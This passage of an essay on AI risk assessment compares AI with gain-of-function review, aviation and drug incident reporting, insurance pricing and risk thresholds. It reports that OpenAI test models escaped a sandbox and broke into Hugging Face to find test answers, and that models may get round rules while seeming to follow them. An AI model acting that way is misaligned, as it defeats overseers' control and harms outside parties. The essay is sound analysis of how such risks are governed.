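Seasonal flu has the highest figure because laboratories handle it under looser precautions than the others. Every figure is a ratio, so even the fairly narrow ranges don't show how often infections happen. If a laboratory working on seasonal flu has an infection once in 10 years, the same laboratory would have a SARS infection about once in 330 years, but the table is also consistent with rates of once in 100 years and once in 3,300.

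Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* why their firm, Gryphon, could not give the government the absolute risks it had asked for. Human error dominated the risk. In one scenario, a worker was roughly 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Gryphon found only one direct source, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it took most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no complete record of laboratory accidents, or even of how many high-containment laboratories it had.

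Risk ratios are hard to use in decisions. The NSABB working group's draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) points out that a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large one may. It adds that a twofold difference is probably within the margin of error.

The ratio also depends on which virus the analyst compares the new one with. Gryphon's summary compared altered pandemic flu strains with the 1918 virus, one of the deadliest in history, and most alterations seemed to add little risk. Suppose the 1918 strain has a risk of 16 on some scale, a milder pandemic strain 2 and an altered strain 20. The altered strain is 25% riskier than the 1918 strain but ten times as risky as the milder one. AI developers' relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one, have the same weakness.

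Nobody could say how likely theft and sabotage were, so Gryphon calculated how often they would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. An incident that secretly infected a member of the public would have to happen once every 50 to 200 years. Such incidents had happened often enough for Gryphon to recommend giving security as much attention as safety. AI assessors could use the same method when they have no probability for an event such as the theft of a model. It is easier to judge whether a theft would happen more than once every 50 years than to estimate its frequency from nothing.

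The benefits got no numbers at all, so nobody could weigh them against the risks.

### What the critics said

Some critics thought the assessment too alarming, and others thought it too relaxed. NSABB (2016) recorded the main objections in the minutes of its January meeting. Tom Inglesby, a health security specialist, rejected the 1918 virus as a standard of acceptable risk. He also thought the assessment overstated the benefits, and that its account of them mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. Gryphon's staff partly confirmed this when another participant asked about scientists who avoid gain-of-function methods altogether. They said the firm had tried to interview some but had received little response.

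Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made one of the two altered bird flu viruses, complained that the model left out the extra precautions at laboratories like his. He considered any absolute risk hypothetical, since nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses. But a record with no infections only sets an upper limit on the risk, just as a clean record does for a chatbot. Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech worried that the model treated related events as independent, which could make the result too high or too low.

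Outsiders also had little time to check the work. Klotz had less than a month before the deadline for comments and covered only the chapter on accidents (*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, 2015).

The working group nevertheless found the assessment thorough, and its ranking of projects influenced policy by helping the board conclude that only a small share of gain-of-function studies need extra oversight. The ranking could not show whether those studies were safe enough to do. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such projects case by case.

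### What AI researchers have tried

University ethics boards protect the people who take part in experiments, but their remit usually excludes harm that the results might do to society. Stanford set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap for AI. Applicants to one of its main AI grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel then comments, and the university withholds the money until the process is complete.

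Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve a wide enough range of people, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. That is a good result for a procedure that needs few resources. But the researchers may have answered favourably because they had to satisfy the panel to receive their grants, and changing a project's design doesn't necessarily reduce its risk.

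In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a broader but weaker measure, requiring every paper to include a statement of its wider impacts, good and bad. Authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could say so in a sentence, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. The conference replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and examined, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. It concluded that such requirements need better incentives and clearer guidance. Another 2021 study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found that authors wrote about topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with varying specificity and certainty.

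Public funders have a similar problem with incentives. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that their application criteria stress public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Another weakness of the NeurIPS statements was that authors wrote them for finished papers, so, like the bird flu review, they came too late to change the research.

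AI companies could review their own projects earlier. Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists for routine decisions, since many small choices can add up to a large risk and no committee could examine them all. For larger decisions, OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 calls for safeguards during development and before release, though only for models at its highest capability level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The developers write these assessments themselves. METR's pilot in early 2026 brought in an outside assessor, but the assessor examined agents the companies were already using internally.

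### Where the comparison breaks down

Reviewers of a virus experiment know the virus, the laboratory and usually the property the researchers hope to change. A training run gives them nothing so specific to examine, because the model may get better at hacking, chemistry and persuasion all at once, whether or not anyone intended it.

The biology reviewer also has a funder's leverage, though it is limited because the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow its procedures. Private companies pay for the most capable AI models, so a similar rule for AI would miss the projects that matter most. Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to a grant is probably an allocation of computing time, since nobody can train a large model without one. Controlling that allocation would not help with a method for removing a model's refusals, which a student might develop on a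 rented machine.

The other large difference is how easily the work can be copied. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid lists "proliferation" among the risks that NSABB wanted assessed, meaning that the danger may grow as more laboratories take up the work, some with weaker precautions. A laboratory needs equipment and trained staff to repeat a virus experiment, whereas anyone with the right hardware can run a copied model the same day.

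Research that combines AI and biology is also not reviewed well in either field. The 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make what was designed. A group of officials will monitor how AI affects biology, but this does not replace review of individual projects.

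Reviewers of AI research do have one advantage, because a company can pause a training run, test the model and then resume, and it can log everything an agent does on its systems. Gryphon didn't have records like these, which would have been useful to it.

### Too early to know or too late to stop

Critics of early review can point to the record of AI forecasts. If experts misjudge what models will do within a year, a committee reading a project proposal is unlikely to do better. Dangerous projects are also rare, so even a good committee will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and reviewers catch four of them but also flag a tenth of the harmless ones. They will flag about 104 proposals, of which 100 are harmless. If each false alarm delays a project by three months, the delays add up to 25 years of research time.

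Whether that is too much depends on what the four dangerous projects would have done. If a second, closer review clears nine-tenths of the false alarms, only about ten harmless projects face a long delay. The American biology policy works roughly like this, with a written statement from everyone and a full assessment for a few.

The main argument for early review is that some steps can't be undone. Gryphon judged that future influenza studies would give attackers little new information, mainly because scientists had already published most of what an attacker would want. By then, review could no longer prevent much. The same is true once someone has posted a method for removing a model's refusals online or stolen a copy of a model. For internal use, the last safe time for review may be before engineers connect a new model to the company's systems, which can be weeks before the usual pre-release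 tests.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Someone reviewing a paper on removing refusals can read the method and try it, so the review involves little speculation. Publication is also irreversible, so reviewing the paper first is worth the trouble. Before a training run, the reviewer has much less evidence, and a confident yes or no would be mostly guesswork. It would make more sense to approve the run on the condition that engineers test the model at set points, stop training if it exceeds an agreed score on the hacking tests, and give it no access to the company's own software until someone has looked at the results.

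## Learning from incidents and pricing losses

Some dangers appear only when people use a technology, even after careful review. Aviation and medicine collect reports of accidents, near misses and side effects, and insurers use similar records to set prices. Most public records of AI incidents come from news stories.

### Near misses and side effects

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as two aircraft passing too close. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they reveal weaknesses sooner. But often the only people who know about a near miss are those who made the mistake. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976 to encourage them to report it. Staff remove identifying details from each report, and filing one gives the sender some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers file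 tens of thousands of reports a year, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

After an aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, examines the wreckage and flight recorders, publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. Safety officials also know how many flights took place. If engine failures rise from 10 to 15 a year while flights rise from 1 million to 3 million, the failure rate has halved, although the number of failures alone would suggest that the engines were getting worse.

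In medicine, the corresponding number is doses or patients. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that medicine took more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that made side effects countable. A doctor can confirm liver damage with a laboratory test, and researchers can add up the cases from many hospitals.

Drug regulators often receive reports without knowing how many people took the drug. They can still look for unusual patterns by comparing proportions:

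reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio of the two proportions is 3. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how risky the drug is. A newspaper story about liver failure could have prompted the extra reports.

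Suppose a company's AI payment agent tries to send $40,000 to a fraudster, and a manager stops it. Other companies whose agents run on the same model would benefit from knowing. But the company has no protected channel for reporting the incident, as pilots do, and it may not want its customers to find out.

### What the AI databases count

The AI Incident Database collects news reports and combines those about the same event into one entry. Atherton (2026), one of its editors, writes that it added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Some covered recent events, while others came from working through older reports, including a large group from Kosovo. An analyst who compared proportions as drug regulators do might mistake the editors' attention to Kosovo for a sign of serious problems with AI there.

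The database also lacks a count of how much people use AI. CSIS cites a Stanford figure of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% in a year. If AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by 20%, incidents per use rose by 29%. Atherton told TIME that the increase in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, so some of it may not be real.

Developers could supply the missing number. OpenAI's replay study counted misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, and Waymo publishes its mileage. It is less clear what to count for agents, because one task may involve a single action or several thousand.

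The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause and type of harm. MIT finds that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, sorting can't correct for incidents that never reached the news. In one version of the tracker, only 2% of incidents happened before the AI system was deployed. This doesn't show that development is safe, because journalists seldom learn what happens inside AI companies.

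The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news items "incidents" if harm occurred and "hazards" if harm could plausibly occur. One item labelled a hazard was a warning about the data that AI agents can access. No agent had done anything wrong, so the hazard category is much broader than aviation's near misses.

Incident databases and lawsuits also show very different harms. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study by the research institute RAND. Of 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes, whereas 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. An insurer that relied on either source alone would misjudge which claims to expect.

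Even a well-documented incident may not show how much harm AI caused. Fraudsters took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup using a deepfake of its executives. Since fraudsters also succeed with ordinary fake emails, the loss due to AI could be anything from zero to $25 million. Nobody can rerun the fraud without the deepfake to find out, whereas drug researchers can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't.

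### What developers must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, they have 15 days to report an incident, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will only start publishing annual anonymised summaries in 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many reports it has received.

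The law's limits became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind. Mission Local reports that a state official told a legislative committee the incident "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

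OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but on much narrower terms than in an air accident investigation. The researchers could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so it has produced no reports yet. Illinois adopted the same deadline in July 2026.

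Laws that cover only severe incidents will produce few reports and leave out most near misses. CSIS therefore proposes a confidential, voluntary database modelled on aviation's, alongside mandatory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It argues that reports of AI incidents are safer to share than reports of software flaws because they don't help attackers. That is true of a report that a chatbot invented a medical code, but a report describing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would need more protection.

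### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer's price has three main parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + margin for uncertainty

Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a fire that costs $300,000. The expected loss is $300 per household per year. Insurers commonly aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, so a $500 annual premium would be reasonable. The insurer then collects $5 million a year, enough to pay for 16 fires. It expects ten, and if the fires are independent, more than 16 will occur in only about 3% of years.

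Now suppose the 10,000 customers are companies that use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that costs every one of them $300,000. The expected loss is still $300 per customer. But if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $3 billion, or 600 years of premiums.

Earthquake insurers have a similar problem because one earthquake can damage thousands of houses, and severe earthquakes are too rare to price from past claims. They use catastrophe models instead. Modellers create a large set of possible earthquakes, give each a yearly probability, estimate the damage it would do to every insured building and apply the terms of each policy. They then simulate, say, 10,000 years and rank the years by total loss. The loss in the 100th-worst year is the amount that the insurer has about a 1% chance of exceeding in any year.

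Geology limits how strong an earthquake can be and where it can happen. AI modellers have no equivalent limits, although some have begun to define the events they would simulate. The modelling firm CyberCube, for example, has described six families of AI events that could cause losses. Naik (2026), in *Wall Street Is Gaining Access to New Catastrophe Models*, reports that natural-disaster modellers are also adapting their methods to war. War resembles AI misuse more closely than earthquakes do, because opponents adapt in both.

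Without a reliable model, the price depends heavily on judgement. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 billion, and its yearly probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected cost is then between $1 million and $100 million a year. If the insurer gives equal weight to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the average expected cost is $37 million a year.

The margin could be even larger. An insurer that promises to pay $10 billion needs access to that much money, and its investors will want a return for putting it at risk. If they want an extra 5% a year, the margin is $500 million, five times the highest estimate of the expected cost. An insurer can avoid this by limiting what it will pay. With a limit of $50 million, the expected cost is $5,000 to $500,000 a year, but somebody else has to cover the other $9.95 billion of a $10 billion loss.

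### Exclusions and new policies

Most American business insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and a customer may learn what it includes only in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose co-authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover that nobody has priced.

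Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording that excludes some harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover just because a lawyer mentions AI in a complaint against it. Not every insurer that files an exclusion will apply it, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so.

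Insurers give several reasons. AIG expects claims to increase over time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, also cites the size of the average loss and the fact that customers know more than insurers about how they use AI. The average loss is hard to estimate when individual losses range, in CSIS's examples, from 812 Canadian dollars for a chatbot's wrong answer to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

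Some insurers sell AI cover. One of Munich Re's policies pays out if an AI system's accuracy, which the insurer can measure, falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect this market to grow as cyber insurance did, and think worries about insurability are exaggerated. They may well be right about ordinary losses, which are numerous enough to provide data. But the market seems less likely to cover a $10 billion loss without help.

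### Carpenter's proposal

After the September 11 attacks, the US government agreed to pay most of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Each year the Treasury describes a fictional attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate the claims they would face and how much of the total the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes and how quickly cloud service returns.

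In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed a similar exercise for AI disasters. In one possible scenario, a flaw in a widely used model makes payment agents at 5,000 companies send money to fraudsters for two days. If an insurer covered 200 of those companies and each lost $2 million, it would face claims of up to $400 million. Many insurers would probably discover that they don't know which customers use the model, and it would be useful to learn this before a real disaster. The exercise would also be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

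However, the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. For the $10 billion disaster, the hundredfold range in expected cost came entirely from the probability. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that underwriting would reduce attention to the least plausible disasters, but a damage estimate can't show whether a scenario is plausible. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters also estimate probabilities, independently of the people who write the scenarios. But the underwriters would have no more past AI disasters to learn from than any other panel of experts.

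The estimates would also cover only insured losses. If insurers exclude AI from more policies, the estimate for the same disaster will fall even though the damage hasn't changed. An AI version of the exercise should therefore cover uninsured losses too.

### Would insurance reduce the risk?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could work as a form of regulation. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover those who won't take precautions. But people with insurance have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

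Nuclear power is Trout's best example of insurers pricing a rare disaster. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that American insurers were assuming one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, whereas the Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt per 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis that found the insurers' figure more accurate. But at the insurers' rate, the world's reactors would have had about 36 serious accidents by early 2011, and they had three severe ones. By that count, the insurers' figure was about 12 times too high and the Reactor Safety Study's was about four times too low. Counting lesser damage to reactor cores would favour the insurers more, and their premiums may have included a margin for uncertainty.

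There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Their inspectors' ratings, which can raise a plant's premium, correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. But the insurers never took on the whole risk. A 1957 law required plants to carry insurance and provided government support for larger losses. The insurers' maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has barely risen since.

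Silent AI cover reveals little about the risk because insurers aren't pricing it, and terrorism cover once had the same weakness. Before 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard business policies at no extra cost, and earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars hardly changed this. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices sharply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

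Limited liability weakens the incentive further. A developer with $20 billion in assets that causes $200 billion in damage can lose only $20 billion, so it has little financial reason to insure against the other $180 billion. Contracts also shift losses away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months. If a faulty model makes a payment agent empty a company's account, the loss falls mainly on the company or its insurer, neither of which can repair the model.

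Trout would therefore require leading developers to carry a large amount of catastrophe insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could ease the shortage of expertise by borrowing engineers from its members. CSIS objects to close comparisons with nuclear power because thousands of companies use AI models, whereas reactors are few and easy to find. But there are only a few leading developers, so an insurer could inspect them even if it couldn't inspect all their customers.

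A mutual insurer with only a few AI developers as members would struggle to pay for a disaster. If five developers each paid $100 million a year, they would need 20 years to collect $10 billion. One flaw could also affect several of their models at once. The government would probably have to cover the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. That could make developers less careful unless they had to pay a substantial share first.

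There is a stronger case for having insurers inspect AI systems than for trusting the prices they set. AIUC already requires the AI agents it insures to pass quarterly tests by outside assessors. To find out whether those agents cause less harm than others, someone would have to record the incidents in both groups and how much work each group did.

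## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An insurer can refuse a customer who seems too risky, but the public may still bear the risk, so somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Older industries commonly use four tools to decide this: colour-coded tables, numerical limits, curves that plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, and a rule for judging when further precautions cost too much. AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on how much harm it may cause.

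### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows how urgently someone should deal with the risk. The British government uses a matrix to compare national threats, and the lookup table in PRA for AI is another example.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that such tables can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company grades the yearly risks from its payment agent like this:

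| Chance in a year | Loss up to $1 million | $1–2 million | $2–3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 67% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 33–67% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Under 33% | Green | Green | Green |

A software fault with a 35% chance of costing $1.1 million is rated yellow, and a fraud with a 32% chance of costing $2.9 million is rated green. Going by the colors, the company would deal with the fault first, even though its expected loss is $385,000 and the fraud's is $928,000.

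Changing the colours in a risk matrix doesn't solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the proof. On a graph of probability against loss, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. When a curve crosses the edge between two cells with different ratings, some risks in the lower-rated cell lie above the curve and some in the higher-rated cell lie below it. Those in the lower-rated cell then have a higher expected loss than those in the higher-rated cell.

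The designer can at least make sure that every red risk is larger than every green one. This requires that red and green cells never share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three colours. If the designer also wants no risk to jump straight from green to red as it grows, the colouring in the table is the only one that works for a three-by-three matrix. Its smallest red risk is about $1.33 million and its largest green risk is $1 million, so the mistakes all involve yellow risks.

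Cox also found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the likely harms are mild and the unlikely ones severe, the ratings can be worse than random. Many AI risks follow this pattern, from common, mild chatbot errors to an unlikely but severe human-made epidemic.

The colours and scores also contain value judgements. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) gives an example from the US Army, which scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, and weights severity slightly more. A catastrophe that almost never happens gets 2.8, the same as a highly likely marginal loss. Wall argues that Kaplan and Garrick's three questions need a fourth, about how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick had left that question to the public and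 the democratic process.

### Numerical limits

A regulator can state a maximum probability instead of using colour ratings. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

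Between those two British limits, operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Touzet and colleagues explain that this means adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents an expected $800,000 of harm a year. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it, because the cost is only 1.25 times the benefit. If it cost $20 million a year, the operator probably would not have to. The point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement.

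ALARP is attractive for AI because an assessor needs to know only how much a precaution reduces the risk, not how large the total risk is. Even that can be hard to find out. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. To judge whether that is disproportionate, a regulator would have to know how much harm the monitoring prevents. ALARP also needs an upper limit on total risk. Without one, a developer could release a very dangerous model on the grounds that every remaining precaution was too expensive.

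### Frequency against deaths

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between a hundred accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a hundred. Regulators who care about the difference can use an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least N people. It is the curve from Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, with deaths as the measure of damage. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the whole curve has to stay below it.

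The slope of the line expresses how much worse the regulator considers one large disaster than many small ones:

| Deaths, at least | Most often allowed, proportional line | Most often allowed, steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

The AI risks that experts forecast would exceed either limit by a wide margin. LEAP's median expert forecasts for 2050 were 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and 2% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The larger death toll is 16 million times the smaller one, so even the proportional line would require its probability to be about 16 million times lower. The forecast probability is only 31 times lower. Excluding events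 that do only financial damage would lower the 62% and narrow the gap further. An F-N limit for AI would therefore depend almost entirely on estimates of the worst catastrophes, which are the least reliable.

### Fixed requirements and probabilities

Some safety rules don't mention probability at all. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines fixed requirements, which a system either meets or fails, with estimates of likelihood:

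| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must prevent core damage after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens too | Estimates of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Likelihood and severity ratings for other hazards |
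| Finance | Regulators test banks against set scenarios, such as a severe recession | Estimates of the loss a bank will exceed on, say, 5% of days |
| US Navy submarines | Inspectors need verifiable evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly for new technology, such as the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, which largely ignore how likely an attack is | Estimates of yearly losses in money |

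Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both elements too, and that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. A fixed requirement blocks one route to disaster, however likely people think that route is, but it can leave others open. For example, an aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still lose both. The cybersecurity entry is a severity score, which doesn't guarantee that a system will survive an attack. Adapting opponents matter more in cybersecurity than in the other four industries, so it may be the best guide to what AI regulators can expect.

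It is hard to guarantee that an AI system is safe. No laws let assessors calculate what a trained model will do from the numbers inside it, as an engineer can use the laws of aerodynamics to calculate from an aircraft's weight and thrust whether it will climb on one engine. Assessors also cannot list every accident that a general-purpose model would have to withstand. Touzet and colleagues add that models sometimes get round a rule while appearing to follow it, and that nobody can safely stage some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system, to test the safeguards. They therefore want more research on AI that can be mathematically proven safe.

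Until such research succeeds, developers can put fixed limits around a model more easily than inside it. If a bank's software refuses to let a payment agent send more than $50,000 a day, the company can't lose more than that through the account each day, however the agent behaves, provided the agent can't change the limit. The same approach doesn't work for a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, because the harm happens outside the developer's control.

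### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold triggers precautions when a system reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to break into a defended network unaided. The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

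Risk thresholds address what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Capability thresholds are easier to apply, but a developer may choose them without knowing how much harm they allow. Koessler and colleagues propose combining the two. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then use a risk model to identify which capabilities would push the risk above that level, given certain safeguards. Those capabilities become the thresholds that the developer mainly relies on for its decisions.

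For the bank theft, suppose the limit is a 2% chance per year that a criminal group uses the model to steal at least $5 million. If restricted access gives the group a 10% chance of getting the model, its chance of success with the model can be as high as 20%. If anyone can download the model and the group's chance of getting it is 90%, its chance of success can be no higher than about 2.2%. Experts might judge that a group reaches 20% when the model solves half the tasks in a hacking test, and 2.2% when it solves a tenth. The capability threshold would then be a score of 50% for restricted access and 10% for open release.

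After that, the developer can decide from the test score alone. But any error in the risk model is now built into the threshold. If criminals really have a 1-in-5 chance of getting the restricted model, a model that scores just under 50% carries a risk of almost 4%, and the hacking test won't reveal this.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds make it harder for companies to choose a limit that fits the result, and can help them spend their safety budgets consistently across different dangers. But a strict limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them automatically. This is sensible while estimates of the same risk can differ by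 a factor of ten, though it leaves developers more room to explain away an unwelcome result.

### From a test result to a release

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At "Critical", it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

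In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It describes tiers of model ability in hacking, weapons and escaping human control. It compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as older AI models spread. The framework defines severity in numbers but doesn't set a maximum probability, which a complete risk threshold also needs.

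The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how such a framework works in practice:

1. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused some work and slowed the model's development, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.
2. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.
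3. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards.
4. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later that month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

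The Critical rating, the highest in the framework, delayed the release by weeks and led to stronger safeguards, but it did not prevent the release. This is consistent with the framework, which never treated Critical as a ban. OpenAI acted on the possibility of danger before it had proof. But the final decision depended on whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how much risk OpenAI accepted.

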